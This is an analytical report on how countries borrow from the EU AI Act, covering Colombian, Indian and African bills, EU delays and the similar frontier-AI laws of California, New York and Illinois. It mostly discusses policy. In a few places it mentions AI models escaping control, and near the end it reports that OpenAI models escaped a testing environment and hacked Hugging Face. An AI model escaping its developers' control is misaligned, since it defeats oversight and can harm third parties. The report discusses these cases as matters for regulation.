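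The two texts show that adapting the EU Act does not always move a bill further from it. The May bill put everyone who creates, imports, sells or uses an AI system into one category, the "AI responsible party", whereas the EU Act separates providers from deployers and gives them different duties. Bill 43 came closer to the EU Act by distinguishing developers, providers, implementers and users and assigning responsibilities by role.

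The bans also moved closer to the EU Act's. The May bill prohibited AI systems that humans could not correct or shut down, which the EU does not ban as such, as well as systems meant to control a person's will and systems that discriminate against or repress groups. Bill 43, as described in Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular*, banned hidden manipulation and social scoring, and allowed live facial recognition in public places only with a judge's permission and in urgent cases, such as a search for a missing person. Its high-risk uses included hiring, state subsidies, predictions of reoffending and police investigations. All of these have close equivalents in the EU Act.

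Other parts were Colombian. Employers would have to plan retraining for workers who lose tasks to automation, and schools would teach about AI from the basic level up. The principles include technological sovereignty and the participation of ethnic peoples and rural communities. According to Semana, Bill 025 adds principles on the use of local knowledge and on free competition. The EU Act already requires every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox, in which firms test new systems under supervision, though the legislators present sandboxes as an innovation that puts Colombia ahead of the region.

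None of these texts has become law. The ministers' memorandum lists four earlier AI bills that Congress had shelved or their sponsors had withdrawn since 2020. The May 2025 bill also failed, and Bill 43 lapsed without a vote on 19 June 2026, although President Gustavo Petro had asked Congress to treat it as urgent. The technology industry had called for its withdrawal. Lozano (2026), in *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley*, reports the industry's argument that 91.8% of Colombian firms are small or medium-sized and that only 2.4% of those use AI. These figures could equally support the bill, because they suggest that rules for high-risk systems would affect very few small firms. The industry's better point is that the prospect of such rules might discourage the other 97.6% from starting to use AI.

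Petro's party introduced Bill 025 shortly before it left office. Another lawyer quoted by Semana, Lorenzo Villegas-Carrasquilla, expects the new government not to support it in its present form. Colombian drafters have had access to foreign examples and a finished European model for several attempts, so their difficulty is getting a bill through Congress.

### Duties over models that deployers cannot inspect

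The most detailed criticism of Bill 025 is Daniel Arias Rivera's *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act* (2026). Arias Rivera accepts that Colombia needs AI rules and can learn from Europe. However, he argues that it can import the EU's principles but not the institutions that make them enforceable. The EU has national authorities, technical experts and a market of hundreds of millions of people. He expects that without these, Colombia's law would burden local companies and do little to restrain the foreign companies that build the most powerful systems.

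His main example is the division of duties. In Europe, most duties for a high-risk system fall on the provider, while the deployer must mainly use it properly, with human oversight and monitoring. A small Colombian company will often deploy a foreign system without access to its training data, its design or the provider's tests, so it can't explain or audit the model in any depth. If Colombian law required deployers to do so, they would have the heaviest duty despite being the least able to meet it.

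It matters how much a deployer can find out without looking inside the model. In an invented example, a company in Medellín uses a foreign tool to sort 100 job applications, 40 from women and 60 from men. The tool shortlists 10 of the women (25%) and 24 of the men (40%). The company can see this gap in its own records and have a person reread the rejected applications. But if the tool treated men and women alike, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 15 points about 12% of the time. With 1,000 applications and the same percentages, chance would almost never produce such a gap. Few small companies receive 1,000 applications, but a provider can pool the records of all its customers.

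The example supports Arias Rivera's argument about audits, but it also shows that a law can place useful requirements on deployers. They can keep records, let people appeal to a human and stop using a tool that gives bad results, although they cannot test it for rare failures or explain why it fails.

On paper, the Colombian texts answer part of the objection. Bill 43 separated the roles and applied to anyone whose system directly affects people in Colombia, wherever the developer is based. Arias Rivera would presumably reply that a duty on a California company has little effect if no Colombian authority can investigate the company. The EU can threaten to shut companies out of a market that few want to lose. Colombia's market is much smaller, and a provider might respond to strict duties by leaving.

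Neither side discusses a cheaper option. Companies that sell to Europe will have to prepare documents for European regulators and customers anyway, and a Colombian law could require deployers to obtain these documents and follow the instructions in them. This would use the EU's power over providers instead of trying to recreate it, but it would work only for systems sold in Europe, and only once the EU's own rules apply.

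Arias Rivera also doubts that the responsible authority could do its job. The bill gives that role to the science ministry, which would have to supervise impact assessments in banks, hospitals and police forces. The ministers' 2025 memorandum gives him some support, since they write that the law would require no additional direct spending and that the agencies involved would cover a "moderate" cost from their existing budgets, perhaps with help from international organisations. Bill 43 also set up an advisory council of unpaid experts. Arias Rivera describes the likely outcome using the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' distinction between recognising a right and creating the conditions that guarantee it.

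Arias Rivera's last objection concerns the power to decide what is high-risk. Under Article 5 of Bill 025, the authority can add uses to the high-risk list by a reasoned decision after public consultation, and Article 7 lets it issue binding technical recommendations on how risky a system is. Since the classification determines a company's legal duties, he wants clear criteria in the statute and effective review. The EU Act gives the European Commission a similar power to change its high-risk list, but the Parliament or the governments of the member states can block the change. Such a power is useful because a list written in 2026 will soon miss important uses, though a ministry that also promotes AI research might be slow to use it.

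### The wrong problem, or too many laws

*AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines* (Ferrer, 2026), an opinion article, argues that the EU AI Act doesn't suit the Philippine economy because the EU wrote it for places that develop frontier AI, while the Philippines only uses it. Ferrer's main worry is the outsourcing industry, which employed 1.57 million people in 2023 and produces 7.4% of the country's income. He cites an estimate that 89% of the industry's jobs face a high risk of automation. He also describes a deepfake video of students that a senator and a mayor shared during a political dispute in 2025.

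The criticism best fits the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which is about developers. A country without any can probably do without most of that chapter. The bans and the high-risk rules mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit, which occur everywhere, and the transparency rules cover deepfakes. Ferrer is right that nothing in these rules protects a call-centre worker whose employer buys a chatbot. The Colombian drafters added a chapter on retraining to address this, but Lozano complains that none of the new Colombian bills starts from a serious study of what AI does to employment.

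In allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u, who study technology law and policy, object to the African bills partly because governments keep passing digital laws without enforcing earlier ones. Many African countries have data-protection laws but no working authority, and some have announced AI strategies without funding the institutions meant to carry them out. An AI law passed in these conditions will probably go unenforced too.

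Yilma and Mutung'u also object to what they call the Europeanisation of African law. Kenya's and Ethiopia's bills both adopt the EU's risk-based approach, and earlier African data-protection and cybercrime laws drew on European texts too. The two do not think the European approach is bad in itself, but it assumes mature digital markets, well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights. They suspect that some governments legislate partly to look modern, which is close to isomorphic mimicry.

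They want drafters to first ask how technology companies use AI in the country, how false stories spread there, and who benefits when the state uses AI in welfare or policing. Drafters should also ask who controls the data, who suffers when a system makes a mistake, and whose interests nobody protects. One of their examples is content moderation software, which works poorly in African languages. A drafter who started from that problem might write a duty to test products in the languages of their users, which is not prominent in the EU AI Act.

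The record of data-protection authorities supports the first objection well, but that doesn't mean a country should wait. A government that cannot enforce an old law may still need a new one if the old one doesn't cover the harm. It could also give new duties to a regulator that already works. Kenya's bill instead creates an AI Commissioner, who will need their own staff and money. The second objection is harder to assess, because nobody knows whether African data-protection laws would have worked better with local content. Yilma and Mutung'u say only that "perhaps" the lack of local content explains the poor implementation. The cases of Zimbabwe and Trinidad and Tobago suggest that money and political independence matter more than where a law's wording comes from.

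### The case for borrowing

Supporters of borrowing reply that a ministry with few lawyers should not assign them to problems that others have already worked on. The EU AI Act already contains definitions, a list of dangerous uses and documentation requirements for providers, so a small team can spend its time changing what does not fit its country.

An Indian version of this argument starts from harm that happened without a law. In the state of Telangana, a computer system wrongly matched a widow's late husband, a rickshaw puller, to a car owner with a similar name, and the family lost its subsidised rice. Thousands of families lost benefits through the same system and had to prove that they were poor. Pattanaik writes in *From Guidelines to Law* (2026) that no law required an official to check or explain the decision. India's government said in November 2025 that India did not need a separate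 AI law, but by July 2026 its top technology official thought the time for one had probably come.

Pattanaik wants India to borrow the EU's risk-based design, learn from Europe's difficulties and build on India's public digital infrastructure. He would also hold the state to the same standard as business. Most existing Indian rules are aimed at companies and come from a single ministry without a vote in parliament. The ministry can withdraw them as easily as it issued them, while a statute copied from abroad would at least be harder to undo. In March 2024 the ministry told companies to get permission before releasing "unreliable" models, then dropped the requirement about two weeks later after industry protests.

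The Telangana case also weakens the complaint that European categories are foreign to poorer countries. The EU Act's high-risk category includes systems that decide who gets public benefits, and a wrong decision does more harm to a family that depends on subsidised food.

Brazil's Senate adapted the EU AI Act, keeping its risk tiers but adding rights for people affected by AI. They would have the right to know when they are dealing with AI and, for high-risk systems, to demand an explanation, contest the decision and ask for human review. The EU Act is mainly a product-safety law, and most of its duties are between companies and regulators. Under the Brazilian bill, people could act without waiting for a regulator, which matters most where regulators are weak. The Latin American tradition of *habeas data* similarly gave people rights over their records. The Senate also put the existing data-protection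 authority in charge of coordination, which avoids creating a new regulator.

Borrowing helps only if drafters spend the time it saves on adapting the text to their own country. Colombia's drafters wrote chapters on workers and education, but the government, which expected no new spending, had not adapted the most expensive part of the European system.

### Mutual experimentation or a Brussels effect

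Before most of the AI Act applied, Crum asked whether it was likely to spread as the GDPR had. He compared the Brussels effect with experimentalist governance, a theory of what happens when several governments face the same problem, none is sure which tools will work, and no central body sets the rules. Each government chooses its own policy, watches the others and copies selectively. Policies may converge on what proves effective, or stay different where conditions differ.

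Crum concluded that the Act's influence abroad would look more like experimentation, partly because of the technology and partly because of the Act's content. When the EU regulated the internet, it could build on settled law because privacy and defamation were already familiar problems, but the risks of AI are much more uncertain. Companies may also welcome AI regulation, because customers are more likely to trust a product that the state has vouched for. And the AI market may not end up dominated by a few very large companies that apply one standard worldwide. The Act itself is largely procedural. It requires companies to assess and manage risks and leaves many details to be settled later, so other countries have less of a finished standard to adopt.

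Crum makes clear that this was a forecast, not a measurement. Of his arguments, the one about market concentration looks weakest for the most capable models, which come from a few companies. It is more convincing for the many ordinary systems built on those models.

Later cases partly fit Crum's theory. South Korea and Japan chose lighter rules and Brazil added rights, which looks like selective copying. Colombia's ministers surveyed twelve countries before writing their bill, but they compared the contents of foreign rules, not their effects, and took the central structure from one place. Crum's theory also has governments monitoring each other's results, which none of the borrowers could do with high-risk rules that had not yet taken effect. The pattern so far is better described as several governments adopting the same untested approach, each with its own changes.

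Experimentation should also mean that the EU learns from others. It did so when drafting the Act, as Almada notes that the definition of an AI system comes from the OECD. Crum mentions a different kind of influence, pressure from the American government and European companies, as a reason the Commission considered pausing the Act in 2025.

Almada sees further obstacles to the Act's spread. The EU has limited powers over fundamental rights, so its Act is not necessarily stricter than what other countries want. A company that complies with it might therefore still break the law elsewhere. Many countries lack the expertise to apply its rules on high-risk systems. Businesses may lobby against copying the Act, and some governments want their own solutions as a matter of digital sovereignty. He also warns of regulatory monocultures, in which many laws rest on the same concepts and one change in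 technology or society can make them all unsuitable at once.

### How the EU changed its own act

The EU postponed its high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The AI part of the package came into force in July 2026. The delay in technical standards was a serious obstacle because the standards translate phrases such as "appropriate accuracy" into tests that a company can run.

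| Rules | Start date in the 2024 text | Start date after the amendment | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and education | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products already under EU safety law, such as toys and lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months |
| Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models | August 2026 | August 2026 | None |

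The Commission had first suggested that the high-risk rules apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the dates in the table. The Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which give companies more certainty but could force another delay if the standards are late again.

The amendment also added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. A legislature that copied the original list of eight bans would have to add this one itself.

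The effect of the EU's delay of its first high-risk rules to December 2027 depends on whether a country copied the Act's interval or its calendar date. The Act originally gave companies 24 months between its entry into force and those rules. A country that copied this interval and passed its law in January 2026 would start in January 2028, one month after the EU, without changing anything. A country that copied the calendar date would have started in August 2026, 16 months before the EU. Its companies would have had to meet requirements for which no European standards existed, and few countries could write their own in time.

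An early start would also make Arias Rivera's problem worse. Until December 2027, the EU does not require providers of most high-risk systems to have their documents ready. If another country's law applied sooner, deployers there would have to assess these systems without European documents to rely on. Providers of general-purpose models are an exception because they must already give information to companies that build products on those models.

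South Korea has avoided the problem by setting its own timetable. Its act took effect in January 2026, almost two years before the EU's main high-risk rules, with its own guidelines and a grace period for fines. Colombia's Bill 025 reached Congress in the same month as the EU's amendment and is not yet law, so legislators could still decide to start the high-risk rules only when usable standards exist.

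A country that has already passed a copy of the EU AI Act may take much longer to correct its law than the EU did. The Commission proposed its amendment in November 2025, and it was in force eight months later. Colombia's Congress has tried for six years to pass a general AI bill and has not succeeded. A legislature that works at that speed would do better to keep the bans, rights and penalties in the statute and put dates and technical lists in regulations that a ministry can change, with the safeguards that Arias Rivera asks for.

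## How rules for frontier AI came to resemble each other

Legislatures rarely copy each other's AI bills, but laws on frontier AI are an exception. Between September 2025 and July 2026, the governors of California, New York and Illinois signed laws regulating the developers of the most capable models, and much of the wording is identical. New York and Illinois copied it from California's law, not from a curated library. California's legislators had required much of what the leading companies already did voluntarily.

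### California's law

California's first attempt was much stricter. Senate Bill 1047 of 2024, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on the operators of large computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and commissioned a report from a group of experts. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

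The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they detect dangerous capabilities, decide on safeguards and protect their models from theft.

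The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helped someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The state sets no standard for safeguards, so a company can comply by keeping its own promises, even if they are weak.

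The bill also became milder shortly before it passed. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), amendments removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

### How New York and Illinois used it

New York's legislature had passed a different bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $30 million. In July the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared it with bills in California and Michigan and concluded from their differences that the debate was not settled.

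New York Governor Kathy Hochul offered to sign the act only if legislators rewrote it. Her opening proposal was "nearly verbatim" California's law, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She explained in a memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

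The sponsors won back some of their provisions. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) lists further differences from California, including a new state office that can write rules and a fee on large developers to fund it. The final law omits the ban on unsafe releases, and earlier amendments had already removed audits and whistleblower protection.

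The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the bill that replaced the original text, clearly copies from California's bill. California's legislators had written that they wanted "more transparency, but collective safety" would depend partly on developers taking due care. New York's legislators kept the sentence and changed "but" to "and". They also added a section on the loss of equity, a subject California's bill had covered only since the September amendments, which added an exemption for falls in a company's market value.

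Illinois followed in 2026. Its Senate Bill 315 began in January 2025 as a technical change to a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. In May 2026 the Senate replaced the whole text, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a safety framework to cover the same ten topics as in California, in the same order. The list differs only in capitals, punctuation and the use of "subsection" instead of "subdivision". The definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident are also nearly identical. The Illinois law would easily meet the standard of ten matching sentences that Pham and colleagues used to identify copies of model bills.

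Other parts of the Illinois act resemble New York's, such as the 72-hour deadline, a required disclosure filing and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The main addition is a yearly audit, starting in 2028. A large developer must hire an independent third party to check whether it follows the law and its own framework, give the auditor access to unredacted documents, and publish a summary of the findings. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result.

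| | California | New York | Illinois | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (operations) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵, or designation by the Commission |
| Revenue needed for the full duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Independent checks | Optional, but developers disclose them | Optional, but developers disclose them | Yearly audit | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
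| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, frameworks and audits in 2028 | Enforceable since August 2026 |

### Whether the drafters coordinated

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as appearing to be deliberately coordinated, with California providing transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois audits. This is an inference from how well the laws fit together, and New York's history doesn't support it. The sponsors there had passed their own, stricter bill and fought the governor over California's wording. One of them, Alex Bores, said afterwards that they had proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling".

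The evidence of coordination is better after that. Hochul presented her law as part of a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Illinois modelled its bill on the other two laws and that the advocacy group Secure AI helped to shape it. An OpenAI representative told an Illinois Senate committee in April 2026 that the three states could lead with "aligned frameworks". By then the politicians and companies wanted the laws to match, but nothing public shows that the three states drafted them together.

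### Nine frameworks compared

The broadest comparison is CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which runs to June 2026. CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a think tank in Washington. It compared six state bills (the two from California and those from New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts) with three other texts:

- the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models
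- the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024
- a proposal by the AI company Anthropic, written for legislators

For each text, CSIS recorded which duties it contained, whom they bound and which risks they covered. All nine texts call on developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess each model's risks, and take steps to reduce them. The texts differ more in the models and harms they cover. All the American bills address mass-casualty weapons, serious crime with little human control and cyberattacks, and most also address loss of control. The European code also covers risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation.

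The AI Act does not explain how providers of the most capable models should carry out their duties, so the voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Signatories must use outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already considered safe enough or they can't find qualified experts. They must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15.

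The four shared measures are weaker evidence of a worldwide consensus than nine independent texts would be. New York and Illinois copied much of California's law, Massachusetts adopted its definition of a covered developer, and Anthropic had signed the Seoul commitments before it wrote its own proposal. As in the earlier Bayesian updating example with ten governments, agreement is weaker evidence when some parties copied others. The CSIS comparison also mistakenly lists a 15-day reporting period for Illinois, where the enacted text gives developers 72 hours.

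CSIS also found that modest bills close to industry practice became law while stricter ones failed. None of the newer state bills includes the shutdown duty from SB 1047. New York dropped its release ban, and California and New York dropped compulsory audits. CSIS suggests a "lock-in effect", in which other states moved quickly towards California's text once it became an accepted benchmark.

Illinois partly contradicts this finding. Its act requires the audits that the other two states dropped, yet it passed the House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, while TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. It may be easier to add one strict duty to a text that companies already accept than to pass a strict bill from scratch, but there are too few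 bills to be sure.

### The history of the compute threshold

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". This threshold was meant to apply until the Commerce Department defined better technical criteria. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the figure had already spread.

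| Rule | Threshold | Other conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ | 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | Commission can designate other models | Enforceable |
| South Korea, 2025 draft decree | 10²⁶ | Act leaves the number to the government | Act in force since January 2026 |
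| California SB 53, New York and Illinois | 10²⁶ | $500 million in revenue for the full duties | In force in California, from 2027 elsewhere |

The order's unusual phrase "integer or floating-point operations" reappears in SB 1047, SB 53 and the Illinois act, so their wording fairly clearly derives from the order. The state laws did not adopt its lower threshold for biological models because they apply only to general-purpose models. In Europe, the idea of a compute threshold influenced legislators more than the order's specific number did. According to CSIS, the order became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, but they chose a threshold ten times lower.

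Legislators reused the threshold of 10²⁶ operations with little argument about danger. The figure was provisional in SB 1047 too, since the definition was to apply only until 2027, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The California Legislature's record shows that Wiener explained the threshold in an earlier version of SB 53 by saying that companies at this level were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. That suggests they can afford to follow the rules, but it doesn't show that models become dangerous at 10²⁶ operations.

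Later in 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put three models above 10²⁶ operations and about 15 between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. By those estimates, the EU rules would cover about 18 models and the state laws three. The estimates probably miss some models, because all three above 10²⁶ belong to xAI and OpenAI, yet Anthropic told California's legislators that SB 53 would govern developers like itself.

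The thresholds can give the same company very different duties. In the three states, a developer with $300 million in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would have to produce a short report and give notice of incidents, but would not need a safety framework. In the EU it would have the full duties. If it had used 5 × 10²⁵ operations, it would still have the full duties in the EU but none under the state laws.

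The $500 million limit has an even weaker justification. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom had commissioned and SB 53 was meant to implement, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models advised against thresholds based on developer size, because small companies can build influential and risky models. Trade groups opposing the bill quoted this warning. New York's sponsors preferred a test based on computing costs, since many AI developers raise billions from investors while earning little. Even so, the figure that California's legislators had chosen in the last weeks before passing their bill became law in New York and Illinois.

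The numbers may not stay the same for long. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and it must follow a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes. Illinois's first report with possible updates is due in 2029. If California raised its threshold to 10²⁷, the other states' laws would not change with it.

### Where the likeness came from

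The form of California's law and its resemblance to the European code most likely come from what the companies were already doing. Copying between legislatures explains the shared sentences, but not the law's form or this resemblance. Anthropic published its first policy on dangerous capabilities in September 2023. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", though not all reported consistently. Anthropic supported the bill partly because it would formalise what Anthropic and other companies already did.

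The measures that survived support this explanation. The leading companies had already adopted the ones that recur everywhere. Measures without a common industry practice, such as outside audits and full shutdown, vary from state to state or have disappeared. Companies and legislators may also have learned from the same people. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, reviewed a draft of the California report and chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation for the European code. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the report and was a vice-chair of another of the code's working groups.

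The summit commitments are hard to separate from company policy, because companies probably helped to negotiate what they signed in Seoul. The commitments came before SB 53 and the code, and they spread the practice to 20 companies. But the most demanding one, a promise not to release models with unacceptable risks, did not become law in any of the three states. Anthropic followed that promise when it restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, though CSIS notes that no authority could have forced it to.

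Lobbying had the most influence on the choice of text. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed New York's alignment with California because it would reduce a "patchwork" of rules. Companies that operate nationwide would rather meet one standard than three, and they could recommend California's law, which was milder than the bill New York's legislature had passed. This is probably why Hochul started from California's wording instead of editing the legislature's, although she also objected to the bill's vagueness.

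CSIS doubts that the Brussels effect made the rules alike, because the first influential document on frontier AI was Biden's order, and the American and European rules developed side by side. Its argument is plausible, though CSIS was trying to persuade an administration that dislikes European regulation. One rival bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), did use European rules. It would have protected developers from some liability, and a developer could have met its conditions by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements. CSIS also notes that people from the Global South were absent from the whole process.

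Curated libraries seem to have played no part in making frontier AI rules similar. AGORA, a database of AI laws, summarizes SB 53 in *California SB 53 September 2025*, which its editors marked as especially important, but nothing suggests that drafters in New York or Illinois needed the database to find the most famous law in the field. The OECD toolkit appeared in June 2026, after the Illinois legislature had passed its bill, and its questionnaire does not cover frontier AI. Anthropic's proposal, which the company offered to state, federal and international legislators, was the closest thing to a ready-made template, but the template actually used was SB 53, which its drafters had written as an ordinary statute for one state.

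### Bills in Congress

Congress may be the next legislature to borrow from the states, though it could also override their laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump ordered the government to challenge state laws in court and consider withholding funds from states with burdensome ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

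In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would combine the states' main requirements with audits by federally licensed outside organisations, and would override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI also opposes the draft as it stands, but thinks a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

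By late July the House also had a frontier AI bill, H.R. 9925. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) says it could become the first comprehensive federal framework for these models. In September, Senate negotiators went further than any of the three states. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that their draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. If it passed, a power stricter than the release ban New York gave up would apply nationwide, a clear exception to the pattern CSIS found. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026.

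California prepared for a federal law by letting its emergency office accept equivalent federal incident reports in place of state ones. Illinois's act has a similar clause, but federal rules would qualify only if they also required independent audits. The audit requirement would matter only if Congress left the state laws in force.

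## Whether similar rules help countries coordinate on frontier risks

Companies wanted New York's law to match California's because meeting one standard costs less than meeting two. Governments have another reason to want matching rules, because a dangerous model released in one country can do harm in all of them. But regulators who all look for danger in the same way will miss the same dangers. Whether similar rules help therefore depends on which parts are similar and on whether a developer can avoid a strict regulator by moving to a lax one.

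### Reasons to make the rules alike

Governments need shared definitions to warn each other. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents, which the White House called "SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council "AI incidents", according to the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference is probably only in name, because President Trump dislikes the term AI and says "super intelligence" instead. But by mid-November it was still unclear how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert, and the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If China reported any model that broke out of a test but the United States reported only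 actual damage, Beijing could not infer from Washington's silence that no American model had broken out.

Similar rules also leave developers fewer places to move to avoid stricter regulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert assessment of the research, lists this practice, called regulatory arbitrage, among the problems that are harder to solve without coordination. Governments may also hold back safety measures if they think their rivals are not adopting comparable ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a warning that this could start a regulatory "race to the bottom". *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) applies the argument for similar rules to AI agents that deal with each other in online markets, and favours harmonised rules so that misaligned agents, which pursue goals nobody intended, have no safe haven.

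Coordination can work without every country taking part. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which borrows ideas from financial regulation, considers unanimity unrealistic but expects a common baseline in the United States, the EU and a third major jurisdiction to go a long way towards deterring regulatory arbitrage. So far there is little sign of companies relocating to avoid regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their headquarters in California after SB 53 became law, but the law required little that they were not already doing, so this is weak evidence of how they would respond to strict rules.

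Under mutual recognition, a regulator accepts another country's tests or certificates instead of repeating them. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that this does not require identical laws, as long as governments write them so that firms can reuse their compliance work elsewhere. Smaller firms would benefit most, since they can least afford a separate assessment in every market. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts countries into tiers and considers, among other things, whether a country's accreditation body (which checks laboratories and certifiers) has joined an international recognition arrangement, and whether the country has cooperated with others on AI investigations since 2024. Both concern trust between authorities more than the wording of laws.

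Similar domestic rules might also make a treaty easier to establish. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes national regulation alongside new international institutions, including one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. According to the paper, running evaluations together will show national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, where they need common standards. Inspectors under a future treaty would find their work easier if every member already required developers to keep the same records.

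### Reasons to keep them different

When a government copies a rule, it also copies the rule's mistakes. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) observes that regulators in different jurisdictions rely on similar tools, usually aimed at companies that use very large amounts of computation in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that this approach could fail because developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which adds nothing to the training total. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would stay below the threshold in California, New York and Illinois however much it improved this way, so all three laws would have the same gap at the same time.

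The AI Act also has a different kind of gap, in its coverage of testing before a model's release. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that it was unclear whether the Act could be enforced in this case, because the Act generally exempts such testing. A parliament that copied the Act before July would probably have copied this exemption without discussing it, whereas one that wrote its own law afterwards might well have left it out.

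Uniform rules also give governments fewer policies to compare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists reduced experimentation among the drawbacks of coordination, along with lost sovereignty, long negotiations and less freedom to adapt rules to local conditions. CSIS, which warned of lock-in to California's text, values the American states as places to test different rules. Illinois, for example, requires outside audits, while California and New York do not. From 2028 other governments can learn from the Illinois audits, but they couldn't if all three states had adopted the milder text. The comparison will be rough because the same few companies are subject to all three laws.

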